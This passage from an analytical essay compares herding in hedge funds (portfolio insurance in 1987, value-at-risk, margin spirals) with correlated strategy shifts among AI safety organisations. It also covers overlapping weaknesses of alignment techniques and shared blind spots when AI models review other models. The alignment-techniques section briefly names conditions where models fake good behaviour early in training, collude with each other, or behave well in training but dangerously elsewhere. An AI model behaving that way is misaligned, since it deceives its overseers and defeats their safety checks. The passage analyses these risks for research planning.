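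Simultaneous losses alone do not prove that the funds were hurting each other. The technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 fell 2.9% on 22 October, and any fund that owned more technology shares than it had sold short would have lost money. In August 2007, by contrast, the heavy losses began while the market was rising. But there is some evidence that the funds' own selling contributed. Hedge funds were net sellers of about 100 AI-related shares for five sessions in a row from 8 to 14 October, mostly by selling shares they already owned. The crowded trade had also been profitable. Even after the week to 15 October, fundamental funds were up 14.3% for the year.

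### Choosing research without a price

AI safety researchers have no market price to go by, so they have even less of an anchor than momentum traders, who at least see their profits and losses eventually. People probably judge an area partly by how many papers, job advertisements and enthusiastic colleagues it has. All of these increase when more people enter, whether or not the work is good. Some projects do have a partial anchor. Researchers can test a method meant to catch today's models cheating and see when further effort stops helping, but they can't do this for work on systems far stronger than today's.

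AI safety researchers can count their competitors more easily than traders can, because many organisations publish what they are working on. But the count is late and incomplete. Two groups that start the same project this month may not find out until one of them publishes. AI companies also restrict what their staff can release, so outsiders may not know how many people at those companies are already working on a problem. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI employee described the company's review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff.

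Many researchers also have similar backgrounds. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired from organisations that fund or recruit for the same field. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder had worked at OpenAI. Much of the field lives in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and researchers often share offices, friends and funders. Transformer concludes that research gathers around a few small clusters "rather than spreading bets widely". The article relies on interviews and examples, and doesn't count people or projects. Its publisher's main funder is also one of the field's largest funders.

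The article's best example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing, an older, overlapping field, complained that newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods. If they were right, some of the effort was duplicated. But not every organisation stayed fully committed. Google DeepMind was pulling back from part of its own interpretability work when the article appeared.

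Imitation and concern for reputation probably add to the clustering, since a junior researcher whose fashionable project fails can point to respected people who made the same choice.

### Competition for people, models and credit

Co-impact works through prices, so it cannot carry over to research unchanged, but something similar can happen when researchers compete for scarce resources. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Leading models are closed to most people outside the companies that make them, and access varies even among employees. Attention is limited too. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on social media before a conference.

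A shortage of mentors in one field can draw in researchers from others. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that students' demand for advisers had pushed some language researchers into mechanistic interpretability. That eased the shortage but moved experienced people into an already busy area.

Unlike extra buyers of a share, extra researchers can also make each other's work easier. They check results, train the next intake and build software that others use. An area with 50 people may be more productive per person than one with five. Crowding is therefore less certain to do harm in research than co-impact is in trading, and any harm is likely to appear only once an area has outgrown its supply of mentors, models or good problems.

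Credit creates a different cost. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, modelled how competing innovators divide themselves among problems, and concluded that too many of them crowd into the most rewarding ones. A small example gives the idea. Suppose 20 researchers can work on problem A, worth 100, or problem B, worth 25. If *n* people work on a problem, the chance that somebody solves it is n/(n + 5), and each of them is equally likely to get the credit. With 19 people on A and one on B, the expected credit per person is

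100/24 ≈ 4.2 on A, and 25/6 ≈ 4.2 on B

so nobody gains by moving. Yet if 15 people worked on A and five on B, the expected value of the problems solved would rise from 83.3 to 87.5. Much of what the last few people on A earn is credit that a colleague would otherwise have had.

The gain here is only 5%, even though B goes from one researcher to five. The result also depends on people wanting the credit. A safety organisation that cared only about reducing risk would send its next researcher to B, if it could see how many others were working on A. Many people in the field are worried about AI, so the distortion may be weaker than among firms racing for patents. But these people still need jobs and grants, which tend to go to those with recognised results.

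### Whether alignment techniques fail together

A field could be safe with many people working on one technique, if that technique worked. Work on many techniques could add little safety if they all failed in the same circumstances, a possibility Dung and Mai (2025) examined in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They start from defence in depth, the practice of using several protections so that one can fail without disaster. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently of each other, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, that happens in 10% of cases, and using all ten is no safer than using one.

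Partial overlap is nearly as bad as complete overlap. If three techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. But if a single condition that occurs 8% of the time defeats all three, they fail together slightly more than 8% of the time. This makes joint failure about 80 times more likely, even though each technique still fails only 10% of the time.

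Dung and Mai compared seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people rate highly.
- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model does much of the rating, guided by written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outgrow its supervisor's mistakes.
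- In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and alters the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI, the slower project in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, would explain and predict without pursuing goals.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, then trains the systems on the combined results.

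They then asked whether each technique might fail under seven conditions. Developers might refuse to pay the technique's extra cost. AI might become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps. Models might learn early in training to fake good behaviour, or collude with each other. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, might make it misbehave broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Judging an answer might be about as hard as producing it. Finally, a model might behave well in training and dangerously elsewhere.

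| Technique | Extra cost | Extreme or sudden progress | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
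| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

"Yes" means the technique might fail under that condition. The entries follow Dung and Mai's summary, but their written discussion is harsher in places. There they count extreme progress against Scientist AI and say that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion.

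RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share all six of their weaknesses, and RLHF has five of them. All three fit easily into the way companies already train models, which makes them cheap to adopt. Dung and Mai think this fit also explains why they share so many weaknesses. Companies could therefore converge on techniques that fail together, even without copying each other, because each prefers what works with its existing systems. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest clear weaknesses in common with these three, but they cost much more. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed to develop them than companies that fear falling behind.

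Debate and representation engineering are a promising pair because dangerous generalisation is the only condition in the table that clearly threatens both. It is not yet known whether developers could combine them, and Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general system trained through debate.

Their analysis is based on argument and other people's experiments, and they call it exploratory. A "yes" means only that the chance of failure is not negligible, so two techniques with the same entry might still fail on different occasions. They also left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which could protect against some of the same failures. The results give reason to suspect that popular techniques offer less combined protection than their number suggests, but they do not provide a probability or show how many people work on each technique.

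No public dataset measures the overlap between safety organisations well. Someone could apply van Kralingen and colleagues' method to existing lists of research agendas. If there were 50 agendas and two organisations each chose five at random, they would have half an agenda in common on average, so sharing three would be six times the overlap expected by chance. But agenda names could be as misleading as hedge funds' labels were, so a useful measure would have to compare the programmes' assumptions, including about when powerful AI will arrive. A theory group and a campaign for an international treaty may share no staff or methods, yet strong evidence that powerful AI is three years away would weaken the case for both.

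## Shared models and signals that set everyone moving at once

Investors can hold the same shares for years without hurting one another. They get into trouble when they all sell within a few days, which usually takes a common trigger. In two well-known cases, the trigger was a rule meant to keep investors safe: the portfolio insurance that many American pension funds used in 1987, and the value-at-risk limits that banks adopted in the 1990s. Each rule made sense for a single institution but became dangerous once many followed it.

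### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Despite its name, portfolio insurance involved no insurance company. It was a way of limiting losses by selling shares as their prices fell. In one simple version, the managers choose a floor, the value below which the fund must not drop, and hold

shares = m × (value of fund − floor)

with the rest in cash. Take a fund with $100 million, a floor of $80 million and *m* equal to 3. It holds $60 million of shares. If share prices fall by 10%, the fund loses $6 million, and the rule now allows only 3 × ($94 million − $80 million), or $42 million. The fund still has $54 million of shares, so it must sell $12 million, more than a fifth of them.

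One fund can usually find buyers for $12 million of shares, but in 1987 a great many funds followed portfolio insurance rules that called for selling as prices fell. The *Report of the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms* (1988), the Brady report on that October's crash, estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion. Share prices fell by about 10% in the three days to Friday 16 October. Typical rules then called for sales of at least $12 billion, but the funds had sold less than $4 billion. Anyone who understood the rules could work out that more selling was coming.

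On Monday 19 October, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell 22.6%. Portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares directly and about $4 billion more through futures, which are contracts to trade at a set price on a later date. Their futures sales made up more than 40% of futures trading that day, excluding trades by the exchange's own floor traders. The task force found that some other institutions had sold because they expected the insurers to sell.

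Portfolio insurance was probably not the whole cause of the 1987 crash. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, pointed out that 19 of 23 national stock markets fell by more than 20% that month, and most had little selling by portfolio insurers.

Gennotte and Leland's *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (1990) showed how such selling could do more damage than its size suggests. Investors who see a price fall may think the sellers have bad news about the companies, but portfolio insurers were only reacting to the earlier fall in prices. If other investors don't know this, they stop buying, and the price drops further. In the paper's model, the same sales do much less harm when everybody knows why they are happening.

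Safety organisations could also count the same evidence twice. If one group drops its theory work because of a new forecast, a second group may treat the forecast and the first group's decision as separate pieces of evidence. Organisations can reduce this risk by publishing the reasons for their decisions.

### When everyone uses the same risk limit

Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a small, stated fraction of days. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at the 99% level is $10 million, it expects to lose more than that on one day in a hundred. When returns follow a normal distribution with an average near zero,

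value-at-risk = 2.33 × σ × position

where *σ* is the standard deviation of daily returns, the usual measure of volatility. A position of $1 billion with daily volatility of 1% has a value-at-risk of $23.3 million. If that is also the bank's limit and volatility doubles to 2%, the bank has to halve its position. Ten such banks would sell $5 billion between them. Their sales would make prices swing more widely, which would raise measured volatility and might force the banks to sell again.

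Persaud argued in *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge* (2000) that because banks had similar data and risk models, they bought the same assets that had recently looked safe and reached their risk limits at the same time. Regulators who encouraged every bank to adopt the best available model could therefore make the system more fragile. Morris and Shin argued in *Risk Management with Interdependent Choice* (1999) that the models were wrong to take price movements as given, because those movements depended partly on how other banks responded to the same figures.

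Some evidence suggests that banks behave this way. *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (Adrian and Shin, 2014) found that large financial firms' leverage tended to fall when their measured risk rose. But the response is not automatic, because managers can raise a limit or allow an exception.

In both financial cases, the users' own trades moved the number that triggered them. Safety organisations mostly lack this feedback. Closing a theory programme, for example, does not raise AI models' benchmark scores. But safety organisations can still share a trigger, which is enough to make them all wrong at the same time.

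### Ten organisations and one false alarm

Imagine ten safety organisations, each with a 20% chance of a false alarm that makes it drop its slow research. If they judge separately, from unrelated evidence, two of them switch on average. The chance that eight or more do is

45 × 0.2⁸ × 0.8² + 10 × 0.2⁹ × 0.8 + 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.00008

or about 0.008%, roughly once in 13,000 cases. If they all follow one signal, two still switch on average. But now there is an 80% chance that none of them does and a 20% chance that all ten do.

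The average hides this difference, and the variance, which measures the spread around the average, brings it out. For *n* organisations that each switch with probability *p*,

variance = np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two organisations' decisions. It is 0 if the decisions are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. In this example the variance is 1.6 when *ρ* is 0, and 16 when *ρ* is 1.

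Real organisations are somewhere in between. Suppose they all rely on one shared signal in 30% of cases and judge separately in the rest, so *ρ* is 0.3. The variance is then 5.9, and the chance that eight or more switch by mistake is about 6%, more than 700 times the chance with independent judgement.

Adding organisations helps little. At this correlation, the share of ten organisations that switches by mistake varies as much as it would among 2.7 independent ones. For a thousand organisations, the equivalent is only 3.3.

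A shared signal may still be worth having if it is more accurate. If the organisations pooled their money and produced a signal with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the average number of mistaken switches would fall from 2 to 0.5. But 5% of the time the field would lose all its slow research, which would almost never happen with ten independent judgements.

### Two documented changes of plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, changed its plans partly because of METR's time horizons. Its Safeguarded AI programme aims to provide mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. One part, TA1, builds tools for stating and checking such guarantees. Another, TA2, was to fund a team to develop specialised AI that could use those tools. In November 2025, shortly before applications for the second phase of TA2 closed, ARIA cancelled the selection.

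The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple had expected, and METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. Many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop therefore seemed likely to arrive soon anyway. Dalrymple had already concluded that ARIA would probably fund none of the applicants when a colleague asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call soon afterwards.

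ARIA kept TA1 but wanted its tools, which had been aimed at controlling physical systems, to also cover software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with a mathematical proof that it works. Shorter timelines were one reason for the choice, since results in information technology come faster.

In response to a capability signal, ARIA changed its strategy by dropping work it expected AI companies to do without its help, rather than rushing into a crowded area. The decision could create a little of the feedback seen in markets. Dalrymple hopes AI companies will train their models on the open-source toolkit, and if they do, later models may score higher partly because of a safety programme's decision.

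The other decision came from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do as much good as possible. In spring 2025 it decided to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* says the organisation would almost stop publishing articles on unrelated topics and researching careers in other areas. It would also do less to support the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It planned more recruiting, more research into AI risks, and more podcasts and videos about them. It kept its old articles online and continued to advertise other jobs, though with a higher bar.

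80,000 Hours said it made the change because AGI might well arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, and because few people were working on the risks. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so this was a change of emphasis rather than of belief. But it also suggested that readers consider whether their own work should produce results sooner, which could lead many other people to respond the same way.

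When 80,000 Hours announced the change on a forum, one reader objected that smaller projects could not quickly replace a well-known advice service covering many causes. The reader added that even if AI was only five years away, the world would still need specialists in nuclear risks and pandemics. A staff member replied that the website did not reflect how urgent the organisation thought AI was, and that work on nuclear and biological risks still mattered.

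80,000 Hours later lengthened the forecast behind its decision. After January 2026, it replaced "AGI by 2030" with "AGI within the next decade", and it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It kept the new strategy. It had said from the start that it would need fairly strong reasons to change course again, and ten years is still soon. Even so, the case suggests that organisations may change strategy more readily when forecasts shorten than when they partly lengthen again.

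These organisations do very different work and made their decisions more than half a year apart. The decisions show that evidence of AI progress can change strategies, but not that many organisations change strategy at the same time. Announcements are also a biased sample, because an organisation that keeps its strategy has nothing to announce.

The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, is one organisation that did carry on. Neyman's progress update *Competing with Sampling* appeared in the same month as ARIA's decision. It describes a long-running attempt to predict a neural network's behaviour mathematically from its internal structure, and reports that theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest since Neyman first worked at the centre. The centre's researchers presumably knew METR's results well. They may have expected the theory to be ready in time, or thought nobody else would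 develop it.

### Four forecasts in a year

A shared forecast is a poor trigger for action if it moves back and forth. One influential set of forecasts, from the AI Futures Project, changed a lot in the year to November 2026. The project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

| Date | Change in forecast | Main reasons given |
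|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding about three years later than in the group's earlier model | A new model with smaller speed-ups from partly automated research |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding about a year and a half sooner | New METR data and revised judgements |
| August 2026 | Slightly sooner | New methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on company revenue |
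| November 2026 | AI able to replace the best human AI researchers likely in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

The December change owed more to new assumptions than to new evidence about AI. Assumptions mattered in April too. As Kokotajlo and colleagues explain, Kokotajlo had thought that AI would automate coding once it could complete tasks of three years with 80% reliability, and now thought one year would be enough. If horizons double every four months, that change brings the date forward by

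log₂(3) × 4 months ≈ 6.3 months

before counting any new measurement. Kokotajlo made the change because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was so impressive.

The choice of forecaster matters as well. The April update moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. A funder might support slow research only if the median date is at least three years away. It would have supported the research in January and stopped in April if it followed Kokotajlo, but continued throughout if it followed Lifland, who worked with the same group and the same data.

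The group's grading of its own scenario also changed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, preliminary new data suggested 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". They did not know what horizon would mean coding was fully automated, or whether any finite horizon would. They also noted strong disagreement about how far growth would accelerate.

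The November revision relied more heavily on one source. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, METR's team spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff. The team estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an index that combines many tests. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

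METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. At 1.9 times the old pace, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, which agrees with the speed-up of 1.7 times that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. In August, even their most aggressive model-based forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If the true pace were only 1.1 times the old one, the same calculation would give a speed-up from AI of less than 1.1 times, which is hardly a reason to change plans.

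Outsiders cannot easily check which figure is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A safety organisation can form its own view of a public benchmark, but here it has to rely largely on METR's judgement, as every other organisation does. This makes the report closer than most signals to the single shared alarm in the example of the ten organisations.

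By 18 November, less than two weeks after METR's report, many people had reconsidered their timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thought they were right to shorten them but worried that some were overreacting, and asked whether their views really depended so much on the exact points on one graph. Mowshowitz also thought much of the evidence had been available for months. If so, METR's report prompted some people to catch up with that evidence at the same time, which accounts for part of the sudden movement.

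Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, called for a pause in AI development, and Lifland and colleagues wanted companies to pause or slow down substantially. These are changes in what people advocate, and it is too early to tell whether safety organisations will also close research programmes.

### How much the time horizons can support

METR published its next time-horizon results on 20 November 2026, 15 days after the Anthropic report. Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly. They used new, harder tasks because measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the old set, as METR had warned in May.

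Recent estimates of models' time horizons have often depended on very few tasks. In 2025 the best models' horizons were between one and four hours, and according to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks fell in that range. By early 2026, Opus 4.6 was solving much longer tasks, but Cotra counted only 19 that would take a person more than eight hours. Estimates of how long people take are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and for 29% of them the human time was an expert's estimate because METR lacked valid measurements from people doing the task.

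In March 2026, METR also fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Everyone who relied on the chart had relied on the same mistake. ErnestScribbler found another error that had made the estimates too low. Allowing for people's failed attempts at the tasks raises them by 28% to 47%.

Errors of this size change forecasts only slightly if horizons double every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April. At that rate, a 20% overestimate makes a model appear about a month ahead of where it is, and an underestimate that needs raising by 47% makes it appear about two months behind. Errors in the doubling time matter more, because they grow with every doubling that a forecaster projects.

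What the horizons mean for real work is less clear. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a person doing them has about as much background knowledge as a new employee. In January 2026, one of the measure's main developers complained that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions the evidence does not fully support (METR, 2026). Horizons had grown about sixfold in the previous nine months, so the developer was not denying that progress was fast.

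METR's November tests included work that requires judgement. AI models designed new evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models' evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

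Other evidence from the same month would have given a safety organisation less reason to hurry. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

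Naam's comparison is also flawed. It uses little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of the other two companies, and staff may give better models harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. But its errors probably differ from METR's, so an organisation that consults both kinds of evidence is less likely to raise a false alarm at the same time as one that follows only the time-horizon chart.

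### Advice from the same few models

Researchers also use AI models to summarise evidence, criticise plans and write code. If they all use the same few models, a mistake in one model's reasoning can reach many organisations at once, just as a flaw in a shared risk model can reach many banks.

Using several models gives less protection than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same developer, and also between the most accurate models, even those from different developers.

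A shared blind spot weakens a set of AI reviewers much as a shared weakness undermines a set of alignment techniques. If three models each miss a serious flaw 20% of the time and fail independently, all three miss it in 0.8% of cases. That rises to about 6.6% if a shared blind spot forces their verdicts to match in 30% of cases and they fail independently in the rest. A team with three favourable reviews may feel much safer than it is.

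*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports that models judging other models' answers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Errors also became more alike as models became more capable, so better tools may share more of the mistakes they still make.

The similarity extends to open-ended writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25 models 50 times for a metaphor about time. Nearly all the answers fell into two groups, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. If models also produce similar research ideas, groups that brainstorm with them could end up with similar projects without speaking to each other.

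AI advisers seem to copy other traders less than people do. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, had language models act as traders in a laboratory experiment that economists had previously run with people. Each trader received a private hint about an asset's value and could see what earlier traders had done. The models relied more on their own hints and followed the crowd less than people had. But they herded when Hansen and Lee explicitly told them to maximise profit in a setting where following others was rational.

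This is reassuring about imitation, but less so about shared mistakes. In the experiment, each trader had separate information, so traders who ignored the crowd would often disagree. Safety organisations usually see the same public report. If ten organisations give it to the same model and ask whether to shorten their timelines, they may all get nearly the same answer without copying each other.

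AI tools could also affect strategy by changing how much effort different kinds of research take. METR's results suggest that models are much better at tasks with checkable answers than at tasks that call for judgement. Experiments on existing models often have checkable answers, but early conceptual work rarely does. As AI reduces the effort these experiments take, many organisations may shift towards them together, even if nobody's timelines have changed. Some of that shift would be sensible, since each researcher could get more done. But conceptual work would lose people because the tools are bad at it, regardless of how much it is needed.

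## Forced exits through margin calls and lost funding

A forced exit means leaving a position or a research programme because money or permission has run out, whatever one believes about its merit. An investor who has changed their mind about a trade can usually sell slowly, but one who owes money may have to sell within a day, even if the trade still looks good. Lenders and loss limits probably forced some of the quant funds out of their positions in August 2007. Safety organisations seldom borrow, but most of them depend on funding that somebody else can stop.

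### Two spirals

An investor who buys shares on credit has to pay part of the price with their own money, called the margin. With a margin of 25%, $25 supports $100 of shares, so leverage is 4. Brunnermeier and Pedersen, in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, describe two spirals that can start when prices fall. In a loss spiral, losses force an investor to sell, and the sales cause further losses, as happened to the small fund with $25 million. In a margin spiral, lenders also require a larger margin.

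During the crash of October 1987, the margin on one type of share futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000. One bank raised its margin from 25% to 30% for specialists, the official market-makers of the New York Stock Exchange. An investor who has $95 of shares and $20 of their own money in them must sell $15 of shares to meet a 25% margin, but $28 to meet a 30% margin. By the end of 19 October, 13 specialist firms had no buying power left.

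Lenders want the margin to cover almost any loss they could suffer before they manage to sell the shares themselves. They judge this from recent price movements, so in the model they set roughly

margin = a + b × |latest price change|

where *a* reflects the share's ordinary volatility, and *b* how much a large movement today raises the chance of another tomorrow. This is sensible if the price fell because the company is in trouble. If it fell because somebody had to sell, the share is now a bargain, and a lender who knew that could safely accept a smaller margin. Lenders who can tell the difference therefore calm the market, and lenders who see only prices make it worse.

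The two spirals do more damage together than separately. For each dollar that traders lose, the price falls by

1/(k − l) = 1/k + l/k² + l²/k³ + …

where 1/*k* is the fall before any feedback and *l* is the strength of the feedback. Each further term is one more trip round the spiral. If *k* is 10, the price falls by 10 cents without feedback. A margin spiral with *l* equal to 3 makes that 14 cents, and a loss spiral with *l* equal to 4 makes it 17. With both, *l* is 7 and the price falls by 33 cents.

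The fall can also be sudden. In one of Brunnermeier and Pedersen's numerical examples, a share is worth $120 and the traders who support its price have $900. The price can settle at $120, where margins are low, or at about $94, where margins are high. If the traders lose $150 on something else, they can no longer hold the price at $120.

### Five funds with the same holdings

Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2015), in *Vulnerable Banks*, studied how such sales spread losses between banks that own the same assets. The sale that returns a bank to its usual leverage after a loss is

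sale = (leverage − 1) × loss

so after a loss of 5, an investor without debt sells nothing, one with leverage of 4 sells 15, and one with leverage of 10 sells 45. The same fall in price does more harm when heavily indebted institutions own the asset.

Suppose a fund has 100 in assets, of which it has borrowed 75, so its leverage is 4. A 5% fall leaves assets of 95 and 20 of the fund's own money, so it must sell 15 to bring leverage back to 4. Suppose also that each unit anybody sells lowers the price by 0.1%, and that the fund gets the price from just before its own sale. Selling 15 lowers the price by 1.5%, so the fund loses 1.2 on the 80 it still holds and has to sell another 3.6. After that it sells 0.8, then 0.2, and the spiral fades.

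Other funds with the same holdings change the result, even though each of them follows the same rule.

| | One fund | Two funds | Five funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sale by each fund | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Price fall this causes | 1.5% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Second sale by each fund | 3.6 | 7.2 | 18 |
| Third sale by each fund | 0.8 | 3.0 | 15.1 |
| Total price fall, including the first 5% | 6.9% | 10.1% | 30.6% |
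| Each fund's own money at the end, from 25 | 18.5 | 15.9 | 4.8 |

With five funds, the second sale is larger than the first. The ratio of one sale to the one before it is

(leverage − 1) × price impact × number of funds × holdings of each

At the start, this is 3 × 0.001 × 80, or 0.24, per fund in the trade. Four funds bring the total to 0.96, so the sales still shrink, but only slightly. A fifth raises it to 1.2, so the sales grow at first, then shrink only because the funds have less left to sell. The example assumes that no bargain hunters arrive, whereas in August 2007 prices recovered within days.

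*Vulnerable Banks* also distinguishes the risk to an institution from the risk it creates for others. A small bank with large debts is vulnerable because other banks' sales can ruin it, but it isn't systemic, since it has too little to sell to hurt anybody else.

### Selling before one has to

Investors may also sell because they expect others to. *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* gives an example with two traders who each own eight shares, priced at $116 each. Every share they sell lowers the price by $1. One of them loses money elsewhere and has to sell all eight. If the other does nothing, the price falls to $108 and the forced seller receives $112 a share on average.

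If the other trader knows about the forced sale in advance, they can sell their eight shares at the same time. The price then falls to $100, and both traders receive an average of $108 per share. The other trader buys the eight shares back at an average of $104 and ends up $32 better off than if they had held them. The forced seller receives $32 less than if they had sold alone.

Selling early is profitable in this example because the trader can buy back at a lower price. If enough investors with spare cash were watching, they would compete to buy, and the price would not fall far enough for this to work. A run can also start without a forced seller. If each investor fears that the others will sell and that the falling price will then put them in trouble too, selling first is the safe choice. Reassurance may stop such a run, but it doesn't help an investor who needs cash to meet a margin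 call.

Researchers have less to gain than traders by leaving first. An early mover may get a better job in the newly popular area, but nobody can disband a team and rehire it for less a few days later. Withdrawals by funders are more like a run. Suppose a group needs $2 million a year and two funders give it $1 million each. If one funder expects the other to leave, its own $1 million may keep the group alive for only a few months, so it may leave as well, even though both might have stayed if they had talked.

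### The near-collapse of Situational Awareness

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness* (Fortune, 2025). It forecast artificial general intelligence within a few years. He also started a hedge fund of the same name, which bought shares in companies that would profit if he was right, such as memory-chip makers and data-centre owners. The fund also held a stake in Anthropic, whose shares did not yet trade on an exchange.

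For two years this worked extremely well. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) examined the essay in May 2026 and found that most of its forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true, had gained support or were on track. Most of the essay's political proposals had not been carried out. The fund returned 439% in the first half of 2026, according to 李's Chinese news article *AI“神童”折戟华尔街*.

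AI shares dropped sharply in July 2026. Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026), in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*, attribute the drop to worries about companies' huge spending and higher borrowing costs. The Situational Awareness fund had borrowed heavily, and its bets against traditional software companies made its position worse.

Banks asked for more collateral, the fund sold shares to provide it, and the sales pushed prices down further. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that rival traders had worked out what the fund owned and sold the same shares short, expecting it to be forced to sell. They reasoned like the second trader in the eight-share example. In a letter to investors, Aschenbrenner compared the episode to a bank run, with "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability".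 The comparison fits the short sellers, but the banks were making ordinary margin calls.

On Wednesday 29 July the fund tried to sell some of its private holdings, including $3.5 billion of its Anthropic stake, but the deal fell through. Before the market opened on Thursday, the fund sold about $16 billion of listed shares to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund firm, at more than 10% below the market price, which cost it at least $1.6 billion. Zuckerman and colleagues report that Citadel bought only the shares the fund had financed with borrowed money. The fund repaid its lenders and survived with about $10 billion.

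Over the next five trading days CoreWeave rebounded by 47%, SanDisk by 33% and SK Hynix by 19%, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* (2026). Prices probably rose partly because a forced seller had gone, though large technology companies had also confirmed their spending plans. Citadel's main fund had been roughly flat for July before the deal and ended the month up 5.9%.

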